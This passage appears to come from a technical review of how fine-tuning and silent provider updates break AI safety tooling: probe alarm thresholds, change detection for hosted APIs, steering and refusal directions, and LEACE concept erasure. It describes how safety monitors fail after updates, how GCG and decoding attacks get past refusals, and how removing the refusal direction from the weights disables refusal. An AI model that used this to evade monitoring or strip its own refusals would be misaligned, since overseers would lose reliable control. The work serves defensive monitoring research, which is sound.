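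A concurrent study they describe supports the conclusion better. It followed OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B through post-training with a 5% false-positive target, and found that updates to an already post-trained model moved the threshold less than updates to a base model.

The content of the training data also affects how much the false-positive rate shifts. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the base version of Mistral-7B with LoRA on either general instructions or safety data. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times the target for the general adapter and 21 times for the safety adapter. After 100 steps, the figures were 1.4 and 10. Shire and Kim's interpretation is that safety training moves benign prompts toward the side that the probe classifies as harmful. They trained only one adapter per dataset and training length, so the exact figures could change in a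 repeat, but the difference is large. An operator who fine-tunes a model to make it safer should therefore expect to recheck the alarm.

The measured effect of an update also depends on which benign prompts the operator uses. When Phi-3-mini became Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-positive rate on ordinary benign prompts rose by 17%, but it raised 2.2 times as many alarms as before on XSTest's harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Tsatsos found a similar rise on OR-Bench after distillation, although at the probe's default threshold.

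A small neural network used in place of the linear probe failed closed in seven of the nine Phase 1 cells, compared with eight for the linear probe, so the problem isn't limited to linear probes. Hardware doesn't explain it either, because the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer in a control that ran the same Mistral weights on two types of GPU.

### The two-moment model

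Shire and Kim tested whether two simple changes, a shift in the average benign score and a stretch in the spread, could explain the new alarm rates. The mean describes the first and the standard deviation the second. Statisticians call these the first two moments, hence the name two-moment model. It converts each old benign score into a predicted new one:

predicted score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀

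where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values after it. In the worked example, a benign prompt that scored 1.6 moves to 2.26 and remains below the threshold of 2.33. One that scored 1.9 moves to 2.59 and sets off the alarm. The share of predicted scores that reach the threshold is the model's false-positive rate. The formula keeps the shape of the old distribution, so it works even if the scores aren't normally distributed, provided that the update doesn't change the shape much.

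For Phase 2, Shire and Kim recorded their predictions about the model's accuracy before they had any evaluation scores. The model's estimate of the change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of the 63 combinations of update and layer (nine updates, seven layers each). A simpler version that included the shift but not the stretch was that close in 73.0% of them.

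Many of those cells hardly changed, so they were easy to get right. In the 22 cells where the rate moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model was close enough in 77% and the shift-only version in 41%. The gap was wider in Phase 1, where the figures were 86% and 27% of the 120 cells that moved. An operator who corrects for the new average but not the change in spread will therefore often leave the threshold in the wrong place.

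The model explains changes but doesn't forecast them, because μ₁ and σ₁ are calculated from scores from running the benign prompts through the updated model. Anyone with those scores can count the false alarms directly.

### Comparing the checks

Shire and Kim turned the same idea into a test that operators can run with stored benign prompts and no labels. The estimated-rate check assumes that the scores are roughly normal and computes

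estimated ratio = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)]

where T is the threshold and Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. The numerator is the estimated false-positive rate after the update and the denominator is the rate before it. The check raises a flag if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the worked example it is 4.8% / 1%, or 4.8.

A simpler check is to run the stored prompts through the new model and count how many reach the threshold. But only about ten of 1,000 benign prompts lie above a 1% threshold before the update, so the count is noisy. The estimated-rate check uses all 1,000 scores, although it requires an assumption about the tail of the score distribution.

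To compare the checks, Shire and Kim used 156 Phase 1 cells, which cover many layers of each model. They called a cell damaged if its false-positive rate on separate benign prompts had at least doubled or fallen by at least half. Sensitivity is the share of damaged cells that a check flags, and specificity is the share of undamaged cells that it does not flag.

| Check | What it compares | What it needs | Sensitivity | Specificity | Main weakness |
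|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC criteria | Ranking of harmful and harmless prompts | Labeled prompts of both kinds | 0.019 | 1.000 | Misses shifts that preserve the ranking |
| CKA | Activations of the two models | Any prompts, both models' activations | Not measured | Not measured | Ignores both the probe and the threshold |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Whole distribution of benign scores | Stored benign prompts and old scores | 0.966 | 0.543 | Flags many harmless shifts |
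| Estimated-rate check | Estimated share of benign scores above the threshold | Stored benign prompts and old scores | 0.918 | 0.898 | Assumes a normal tail |
| Direct recount | Actual share of benign scores above the threshold | Stored benign prompts and old scores | 0.936 | 0.886 | Few prompts lie near a strict threshold |

The AUROC check uses Duan's criteria, flagging a probe if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. It flagged only two of the 156 cells, though about 103 were damaged on average. The criteria still serve their original purpose, because a new threshold alone can't fix a probe that can't rank prompts.

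CKA, short for centered kernel alignment, measures how similarly two models arrange the same prompts. After subtracting each model's average activation, one stacks the activations into matrices X and Y, with one row per prompt, and computes

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if the arrangements match up to rotation and uniform scaling. Subtracting the averages makes CKA blind to exactly the sort of change that matters here: an update that adds one vector to every activation leaves CKA at 1 but may move every probe score. In the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, CKA never fell below 0.993 at any layer, yet the false-positive rate more than tripled at the layer the probe used.

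The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect changes that may be too small to justify any action. It measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new scores, wherever that gap occurs. With 1,000 prompts on each side, a gap of about 0.06 is statistically significant at the 5% level. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations produces a gap of 0.08, which is large enough to detect, but raises a 1% false-positive rate to only 1.7%.

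The estimated-rate check and the recount perform about equally well on average, but each does badly in some cases. For Qwen2.5-7B, an average of 3.2 layers were damaged, and the estimated-rate check found only one of them. Some errors are probably near misses, because a layer whose rate rises by a factor of 1.9 counts as undamaged and one whose rate rises by a factor of 2.1 counts as damaged.

Updates damaged the threshold in about two-thirds of the cells in this comparison, which makes the checks look more dependable than they would be for an operator whose updates are mostly harmless. If only one update in ten damaged the threshold, half of the flags from the estimated-rate check and four in five from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would be false. A false flag may add little work if the next step is to score a fresh set of benign prompts. The recount seems like the best default because it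 measures the quantity the operator cares about, and the estimated-rate check is a useful second check when the count is small.

Checks that use only benign prompts can't measure how many harmful prompts the probe misses. The Mistral chat update lowered benign scores along with harmful ones, so these checks would have caught it, but they would miss an update that lowered only the harmful scores. Measuring the true-positive rate at the current threshold requires labeled harmful prompts, which an operator may still have from building the probe. Operators also need to protect their reference prompts from tampering, because anyone who can change the prompts can distort the results of the checks.

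### Predicting which probes to recheck first

An operator with many probes and frequent updates may want to know which probes to check first. Duan built a predictor that estimates how much AUROC a frozen probe will lose on an updated model, without running the probe on that model. Its inputs include the model, the task, the layer, the kind of update, the probe's performance on the old model, and measures of the old activations, such as the distance between the averages of the two classes. The predictor uses standard methods such as random forests, trained on the benchmark's results, to estimate the AUROC loss from these inputs.

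A lookup table can already do much of this, because the losses depend so much on the kind of update and the task that the average loss in similar past cases is a decent guess. Duan therefore compared the predictor with eight such tables, using the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses, which is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Each test left a whole category out of the training data.

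| Left out of the training data | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | 0.092 |
| One monitoring task | 0.617 | 0.669 | 0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | 0.026 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | 0.136 |

Duan had set a gain of 0.05 as the standard for a useful improvement, and the predictor met it in every test except the one with an unseen model. The benchmark has only two models, so in that test the predictor learned from one and predicted for the other. Most of the predictor's ability comes from the basic description of each case, which alone gave a correlation of 0.669 in a comparison of feature sets. Adding all the other features raised it to 0.703.

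The ranking can still save effort. If an operator can recheck only 30% of probes, following the predictor's order catches up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the simpler orders Duan tested.

But the predictor can't certify that a probe works, and Duan describes its role as "triage, not certification". It uses no measurements from the updated model, so it can't detect that one safety adapter changed the activations much more than another. It is also weakest on a model that is new to it, which is where an operator might need it most. And it predicts AUROC, which barely moved in any of Shire and Kim's 18 cells. For the Mistral update that multiplied false alarms by 15, even a perfect AUROC predictor would have forecast a loss of only 0.006, far below the 0.05 that counts as a big drop.

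Prediction is most useful when testing requires expensive labels or a separate run for each probe. It helps less with alarm thresholds, because one pass of the benign prompts through the new model produces activations at every layer. An operator can then recount the alarms for all the probes that share those prompts, without deciding which to check first.

### Hosted models that change without notice

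Customers of hosted models usually see only text, so they can't run these checks, and they may not know when the model has been updated. Those who run their own text filters on the model's responses may therefore not know when to recheck their thresholds.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects the behavior users see without public disclosure. A provider can make one without changing the weights, for example by replacing a safety classifier, editing the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text) or routing some requests to another model. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or versioned model names, but only five documented how to stay on a fixed version, and two published a central list of which version each general name pointed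 to. The name deepseek-chat, for example, remained available from May 2024 while DeepSeek moved it through several versions.

No company published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model behind the service was the one in its safety evaluation. One person did the scoring, though a co-author audited the evidence. Abraham and Bucknall could assess only what the companies made public, so a poor score means that customers have to rely on the company's word or run tests themselves, not that the company changes its models secretly.

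The cheapest test uses log-probabilities. Before choosing a token, a model assigns a probability to every possible one, and some services return the logarithms of the highest 5 to 20. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the letter "x" and requests one token in reply. The values vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches with other customers' traffic, so the method averages each token's log-probability over several requests and compares the averages from two periods. A permutation test then repeatedly shuffles the samples between the two periods to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

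This method distinguished changed models from unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.915 in a test on 290 modified versions of five small models. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. An older method, which compares the distributions of longer responses, would cost $146 a year and had an AUROC of 0.670.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 live endpoints, each one model as served by one provider, for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had no independent record to check these against, and the two providers that replied to questions declined to give details. The method also has limited reach, because only 23% of the endpoints they could contact through the marketplace OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

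LoRA updates were harder to detect, which matters because they often damage probes in Duan's benchmark. But the adapters in this test were tiny, trained at a learning rate 200 times lower than the one Shire and Kim used for their LoRA fine-tunes. Larger adapters, like those that moved alarm thresholds, should be easier to detect.

When a service returns only text, a customer can look for prompts on which the model is almost undecided, which *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls border inputs. At temperature 0, the model should always choose its highest-scoring token. But if two tokens are nearly tied, small numerical variations make the answer alternate between them, and even a tiny change in the weights can make the model consistently choose one. The paper's method, B3IT, finds these prompts by sending many short inputs three times each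 and keeping those that receive different answers. It then samples five of them 50 times each as a reference and later takes three new samples of each.

A check needs more than one border input. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same answer three times in a row with probability 1/4, which would look like a broken tie. The chance of this happening on all five prompts at once is only about one in 1,000. On the B3IT paper's own benchmark, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year.

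In a 23-day trial on 53 live endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, a redirect of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. In a broader survey, the method found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints. It failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the first visible word there is not the first token the model produced. This could seriously limit the method's use on reasoning models whose providers don't show the reasoning.

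B3IT and log-probability tracking compare an endpoint with its own past, so they can't show whether it served the right model at the start. A customer who has the weights of an open model can compare the endpoint with a trusted copy. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, rank each response from the endpoint among responses from the trusted copy. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. They tested the method on quantization, harmful fine-tuning and complete substitution.

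An honest provider may run the right model with a different temperature, a penalty on repeated words or a default system prompt. A test that treats these changes as fraud raises too many false alarms, while one that tolerates them may detect very little. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that addresses both problems. Harmless settings tend to shift the likelihood of all responses under the claimed model, while a substitute model produces individual responses that are unusually unlikely. The method adjusts one temperature to fit the whole batch, then counts the responses that are still too unlikely by more than three standard deviations. It compares this count with a limit calibrated on a range of legitimate settings.

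Using 200 requests, which cost under $0.16, and a few minutes on a GPU, the *API-TAIL* method raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits at any of 26 honest endpoints. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the method raised the alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. With the same tolerance for legitimate settings, Zhu and colleagues' rank test detected none of the 10% substitutions in the comparison. Under ordinary user settings, however, the *API-TAIL* method never detected the substitution when the previous Qwen release, served from the developer's own platform, supplied 10% of the answers.

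None of these tests can show whether a change matters for safety. They may detect a single step of fine-tuning that has no practical effect. A test that sends only the letter "x" could also miss a new safety classifier, because the prompt contains nothing to block. Customers can cover some of this gap by regularly sending the service a fixed set of benign and borderline prompts, then counting the refusals and the responses that their own filter flags. They can also run a cheap change detector every hour and repeat the larger test early if it detects a change.

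## Steering vectors after fine-tuning

A steering vector has to change what a model does, whereas a probe only has to detect a distinction in the model's activations. After an update, the activations can separate harmful and harmless prompts as well as before, but the old steering vector can still be too weak, too strong or applied at the wrong layer.

### Choosing a direction, a layer and a strength

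A steering vector usually comes from the same subtraction as the safety direction, but with prompts that elicit the behavior and prompts that don't. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) uses the activations at the last token of the user's turn and gets one vector for each layer. Dividing a vector by its length leaves only its direction.

To choose the layer, *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows a procedure by Arditi and colleagues. The procedure uses 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute a candidate direction at every layer and several token positions, then tests each candidate on 32 more prompts of each kind. It selects the direction whose removal from the activations most reduces the model's refusals of harmful prompts. That direction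 must also make the model refuse harmless prompts when added, lie in the first 80% of the layers, and barely change next-token probabilities on harmless prompts when removed.

The subtraction doesn't determine the strength α, so engineers find it by trial. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes trying five strengths on 200 held-out instructions and scoring the best one on 800 others. A higher α isn't always safer. In *COSMIC* (2025), an "uncensored" version of Llama-3.1-8B became safer at α = 1, but at α = 2 it was about as harmful as without steering.

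### What an update can break

Fine-tuning can change the direction a steering vector is meant to match. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse, using three training methods on largely the same data. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other methods. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025), which proposes holding the direction in place during training, reports drift in every model examined, with the largest shift early in fine-tuning. Public fine-tunes of a single model also vary widely. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, found cosine similarities from 0.18 to 1.00 between the refusal direction of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and those of its relatives. The part of an old vector that no longer points the right way can have unwanted effects, because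 later layers process it too.

The best layer can also change. Chhabra and colleagues ran the selection procedure on five public fine-tunes of two chat models, and each time the result was a different layer, a different token position or both. The selected layer changed from 14 to 12 or 13 in the Llama 2 fine-tunes, and from 31 to 21 in a medical version of Gemma 2. In some cases, the top candidates may have been nearly tied, so that a small change in their scores was enough to switch the selection.

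The right steering strength, α, depends on the size of the activations. A vector of length 5 changes an activation of length 50 by 10%, but changes an activation of length 100 by only 5%. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so moving a vector to another layer usually requires retuning α, even if the vector's direction still works there.

### Moving vectors between related models

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, measured how much of a vector's benefit survives a move. Their vectors aren't differences of means. They trained one vector per layer with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to math problems and leaving the model's weights alone. They then added one model's vectors to a related model, the recipient, and computed

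relative gain = (accuracy with moved vectors − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with own vectors − accuracy with none)

A value of 1 means the moved vectors work as well as the recipient's own, and a negative value means they do harm.

| Direction of the move | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruct to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
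| Base to math | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Math to base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Instruct to math | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Math to instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

The median of the 14 transfers is 0.34, so a typical set of transferred vectors achieved about a third of what the recipient's own vectors did. But 13 of the 14 beat no steering, so an engineer who compared them only with the unsteered model would have judged nearly all of them successful.

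Steering vectors transferred best from the base model to its instruct version, keeping 0.55 to 0.94 of the gain. The instruct and math models were each derived from the same base, but the four transfers between them kept an average of only 0.06. Moving the math vectors to the instruct model kept 0.31 of the gain at 1.5 billion parameters and did damage at 7 billion, so knowing how two models are related isn't enough to predict how well vectors will transfer between them.

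Some of these vectors' effect is very simple, so the numbers may not fully apply to refusal. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector trained only at the last layer mostly makes the answer begin with "To". Adding that word to the prompt produced about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) had more success with a vector built by subtracting means. They extracted a direction for reflection, such as pausing to recheck a step, from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and steered against it to shorten the model's reasoning. That model's accuracy on 500 math problems rose by 17.6 percentage points. The same vector, without re-extraction, added 15.4 and 8.6 points on two other models with the same architecture.

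The model that gained 8.6 points started from a higher accuracy, 72.6% against 60.8%. A comparison with a fresh vector would be needed to tell whether the old one had lost some of its effect or the model had less room to improve. Responses were also limited to 4,096 tokens, so some of the improvement may come from shorter reasoning that finished within the limit.

Engineers can also convert a vector instead of copying it. They run the same prompts through both models and fit a matrix M and a constant vector c such that

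new activation ≈ M · (old activation) + c

A steering vector is a difference between two averages, so c cancels and the converted vector is Mv. This conversion goes in the opposite direction from realignment, which maps new activations back for use with an old probe.

Converting a steering vector may not be worth the effort when the two models are closely related. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, moved sentiment vectors between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its math version and measured the shift in log-probability toward the intended sentiment. From base to math, a vector copied unchanged had an effect of 1.176, and one converted with a fitted rotation had an effect of 1.342. From math to base, the copied vector had the larger effect, 0.938 compared with 0.794. Maps that only reorder coordinates and flip their signs did slightly worse than copying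 in both directions.

Copying a steering vector between separately pretrained models makes no sense, even if their activations have the same length. For Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, Sweeney measured how well one model's activations predict the other's, using R², the share of variance explained. Treating the coordinates as identical gave −0.971, which is worse than always predicting the average. A rotation reached 0.146 and a more flexible linear map 0.467. The software would still add the old vector to the new model without an error message, because the dimensions match.

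Anyone who still has the contrast prompts can usually skip the map, because running those prompts through the new model gives a new vector. A map makes more sense when the original vector took a lot of compute to train, or when the new model no longer shows the behavior clearly enough to extract a new one.

### Old and recomputed refusal directions

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model refuse less, so the original model might supply a better refusal direction than the fine-tuned one. Chhabra and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat and a medical fine-tune of it. The old direction came from layer 14 of the original and the recomputed one from layer 13 of the fine-tune. Instead of adding the direction r to the activations, they changed the weights that write to them:

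W′ = W + α r rᵀW

This amplifies the layer's existing output along r. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. A GCG attack uses an automated search to find a string of characters that makes the model comply when appended to a harmful request. The decoding attacks change how the model samples its words.

| Direction | Layer changed | Ordinary requests | Decoding attack, chat template | Decoding attack, no template | GCG |
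|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0 | 1.4 | 18.4 | 31 |
| Old | New (13) | 0.0 | 2.8 | 10.8 | 4 |
| Old | Old (14) | 1.0 | 3.2 | 11.6 | 20 |
| Recomputed | New (13) | 0.0 | 2.0 | 16.4 | 25 |
| Recomputed | Old (14) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 27 |
| Recomputed minus old | New (13) | 3.0 | 8.0 | 13.6 | 4 |
| Recomputed minus old | Old (14) | 1.0 | 4.6 | 14.4 | 18 |

The old direction at the new layer cut GCG's success rate from 31% to 4%, while the recomputed direction cut it only to 25%. But the old direction came from the last token of the prompt and the recomputed one from the fifth-last, so the gap may not mean that it is better to choose the layer again and keep the old direction.

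Chhabra and colleagues' analysis suggests that the token position matters. At the last token, from which the model produces the first word of its answer, the weight change along the old direction responded much more to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. The change along the recomputed direction was only weakly selective. They didn't steer with a direction recomputed at the last token, which would have shown whether the direction's age matters.

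The subtraction in the last two rows is an imperfect control because reversing r leaves r rᵀ unchanged. "Recomputed minus old" therefore has exactly the same effect as "old minus recomputed", and may amplify much of the old direction. The unsteered model already refused every ordinary harmful request, so the experiment measures resistance to attacks, not the recovery of lost refusals.

The full method, SPECTRA, changes only the part of the weight matrix that is most active on harmful prompts. It reduced GCG's success rate in all five fine-tunes, from a range of 31–66% to 0–47%. Each fine-tune had its own settings. For example, the strength for the attention weights was 0.07 to 0.10 for the Llama models and 0.01 for the Gemma models. The false refusal rate on 1,000 benign instructions changed by −0.8 to +1.3 percentage points.

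In the same comparison, ordinary activation addition increased false refusals by an average of 94 points. A model that refuses nearly everything would have a very low attack success rate, so attack success means little unless false refusals are reported too.

A model with weakened alignment can still supply a useful refusal direction. In the *COSMIC* tests, directions extracted from weakly aligned models lowered attack success by 10–20%, with little effect on false refusals. Most of the evidence for keeping the old direction, rather than recomputing it after fine-tuning, therefore comes from one medical fine-tune.

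### One safety direction for a family of fine-tunes

The Safety Direction Adapter applies an old direction to many fine-tunes without recomputing it. Han and Takahashi start from the aligned chat model that the fine-tunes have in common. They compute its safety direction at each layer, scale it to length 1 to get v, and store the weight change

ΔW = λ v vᵀW

This weight change has the same form as the one made to the medical model. Because its rank is 1, an operator can load it as a LoRA adapter and remove it later. The strength λ is 0.2 for the small models and 0.4 for the large ones. Extraction uses about 6,000 prompts and takes one or two minutes on a single GPU.

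Han and Takahashi tested the adapter on 14 checkpoints with 1 to 2 billion parameters, including the two aligned originals, and on ten larger checkpoints. They scored safety, resistance to cyber misuse, acceptance of benign requests and general ability from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The table shows the average change in points.

| Family | Fine-tunes averaged | Safety | Cyber | Benign acceptance | General ability |
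|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

On average, safety and resistance to cyber misuse improved in every family. In the small Llama models, safety rose by more than the 4.9 points lost in fine-tuning. But the models also refused more benign requests, especially the largest models, where the refusal rate on these requests rose from 58.9% to 66.5%. A cruder version, which applies one direction at full strength to all layers, raised resistance to cyber misuse by 26.8 points in the Qwen3-1.7B family but made the models refuse more than 95% of the benign requests.

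SafetyLock also reuses a base model's directions, but it adds them to activations at run time. It did worse on the eight small Llama models, raising safety by 5.8 points but lowering benign acceptance by 13.8.

The averages hide some failures. Three of the eight small Llama models ended up 1.1 to 2.0 points worse across the four scores. Similarity between the old and new refusal directions didn't predict which ones would get worse. One checkpoint with a low similarity gained 6.5 points, while another with a similarity near 1 gained 0.1.

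The choice of benign prompts had a large effect. The main version's benign prompts include requests that sound harmful but aren't, so subtracting their average may push the model away from answering them. Han and Takahashi replaced these prompts with ordinary instructions for two models that had done badly. With the original prompts, steering lowered benign acceptance by 4.8 points in one model and 4.2 in the other. With ordinary instructions, it raised acceptance by 1.2 and 4.5 points, although the second model's safety gain shrank from 4.6 to 1.6.

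Small differences in these scores deserve little weight. The three language models that judged the answers all agreed on only 22.4% of them, and using a single judge could turn a measured safety gain into a loss. The test prompts also came from the same benchmarks as the prompts used to compute the direction. Han and Takahashi didn't compare the adapter with directions recomputed on each fine-tune, so the results show that an old direction can help but don't show whether it works as well as a new one.

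### Failures that no update caused

A steering vector that has no effect on an updated model may have had little effect on the old one. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* compares extracted vectors with trained ones for nine behaviors in 18 models. For bullet-point formatting, the best extracted vectors scored 0.88 and the trained ones 0.89. For answering in French, talking like a pirate and playing a grumpy critic, extracted vectors did no better than no steering, while trained vectors scored 0.19 to 0.43.

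Other kinds of steering have similar problems. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested vectors on up to 36 models. These vectors condense worked examples of a task, such as translating a word. Results varied greatly, and many models didn't improve or got worse.

A steering vector can weaken because the prompts changed, even if the model did not. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that 36 vectors lost much of their effect when the same model went from the prompts used to derive them to summarizing and writing emails. If an operator updates a model and starts using it for a new task in the same week, a weaker effect could come from either change.

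Comparing the directions of steering vectors can't show whether one still works after fine-tuning. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), one vector worked on other datasets even though it didn't align with the vectors extracted from them. In another model, vectors from different datasets aligned moderately but had no effect.

Even an edit that fine-tuning leaves almost intact may stop working. Glass and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the weights of five chat models, which lowered refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the models on general instructions, about 0.1% of which were paired with refusals. Refusals rose to 61%, although the training restored less than 1% of what the edit had removed, so the models had apparently learned another way to refuse. Reinforcement learning on different data left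 refusals at 7%, so the outcome depends on what the training rewards.

### Rechecking a steering vector

The evidence supports using a fresh vector as the baseline for an old one. A sensible recheck has four steps:

1. Run the stored contrast prompts through the updated model and recompute the vector at every layer. Include the old layer and token position among the candidates, so that a change of position doesn't pass for a change of direction. A few dozen prompts may be enough. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), going from 32 prompts per category to 128 changed the steering results for Gemma by at most 0.04.
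2. Compare the old and new directions at the same layer and position. Splitting the prompts in half and computing a fresh vector from each half shows how much difference to expect from noise. Also check whether the typical length of the activations has changed, since that affects the strength. A large change is a reason to test more thoroughly, but a small one doesn't mean the vector works.
3. Test the updated model with no vector, the old vector and the fresh one. Tune the strength separately for each vector, on different prompts from those used for the final scores. The final prompts should resemble real use and include attacks.
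4. Measure false refusals and performance on ordinary tasks. Compare the two vectors at strengths that produce the same false-refusal rate, because otherwise the one that pushes harder toward refusal will usually look safer.

| Old vector | Fresh vector | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works equally well | The update did little damage | Keep the old vector with its retuned strength |
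| Fails or is weaker | Works | The old vector is stale | Replace it |
| Works | Fails or is weaker | The new extraction is poor | Keep the old vector and check the prompts, layer and token position |
| Fails | Fails | Steering doesn't work for this behavior in this model | Use another safeguard |

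## Erasure projections after fine-tuning

An erasure projection is more fragile than a probe. A probe still works if an update preserves most of the old direction, but a projection has to remove everything that a linear classifier could use. If fine-tuning moves any part of the concept outside the removed direction, a classifier can detect it again.

### How LEACE finds the smallest edit

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) derives a closed-form method called least-squares concept erasure. The method aims to prevent linear classifiers from predicting the concept better than a constant guess under any convex loss, such as the cross-entropy used in logistic regression.

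The first step is to restate this aim as a condition on averages. A linear classifier's average score over a group equals its score at the group's average activation. With a convex loss, the average loss over the group is at least the loss at that average score (Jensen's inequality). So if two groups have the same average activation, no linear classifier can beat one that gives every example the same score. If the averages differ, however, adding a small linear term along the difference to the best constant score lowers the cross-entropy.

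The second step restates the condition as a covariance. Let Z be 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else, and let p be the share of members. Then

Cov(x, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two groups' average activations. The averages are equal exactly when every number in the activation has zero covariance with the label. A linear map P changes this covariance to P · Cov(x, Z), so P must send the old covariance to zero.

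Many maps do this, including one that sets every activation to zero. The third step picks the map that changes the activations least:

x′ = x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all activations and W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of their covariance matrix Σ. Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. Q is the orthogonal projection onto W · Cov(x, Z), so it picks out the part that correlates with the concept. W⁻¹ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result. With two groups and δ = μ₁ − μ₀, it reduces to

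x′ = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Suppose two equally large groups have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and within each group both numbers have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The simplest projection sets the first number to 0, so (1.5, 1) becomes (0, 1). LEACE instead changes (1.5, 1) to (0.8, 1), keeping the part of the first number that can be predicted from the second. That part doesn't reveal the group, because the second number has the same distribution in both groups. The mean squared change is 1.36 for LEACE and 2 for the simplest projection.

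LEACE minimizes the mean squared change for every distance defined by an inner product, so rescaling the coordinates doesn't change the result. But a small change in the activations can damage something useful. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small autoencoders in which two features pointed in opposite directions on the same axis. Erasing one with LEACE reduced its AUROC from 0.853 to 0.502, as intended, but more than doubled the error in reconstructing the other.

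The guarantee also allows unequal treatment within subgroups. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the activations that BERT, an older language model, computed for short biographies. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between its true-positive rates for women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased activations, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158, even though the projection hadn't changed and its guarantee still held. LEACE had equalized the average activations for women and men overall, but not for female and male nurses. Updating whatever uses the erased activations can therefore undo much of the benefit, even if the model that produces them stays the same.

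### The iterative alternatives

Two older methods reach the same goal by training. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the direction the classifier uses, trains another classifier on what remains, and repeats. RLACE uses gradient descent to train a projection against a classifier that is itself being trained to recover the concept.

INLP can remove far more than necessary. In a test on parts of speech, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions from BERT's activations, while LEACE removed 17. Even after INLP, a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. Of INLP, RLACE and LEACE, only LEACE reduced a gender classifier to chance with a small edit, although RLACE came close. LEACE was also about 100 times faster.

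Because LEACE needs only averages and covariances, an engineer can update these as each batch of text passes through the model, without storing the activations. Erasing a concept at one layer changes what the later layers receive, so to erase it at every layer, Belrose and colleagues fit the erasure maps in order, from the first layer to the last. For the same reason, fine-tuning an early layer can make the maps at all later layers out of date.

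### What a small rotation lets back in

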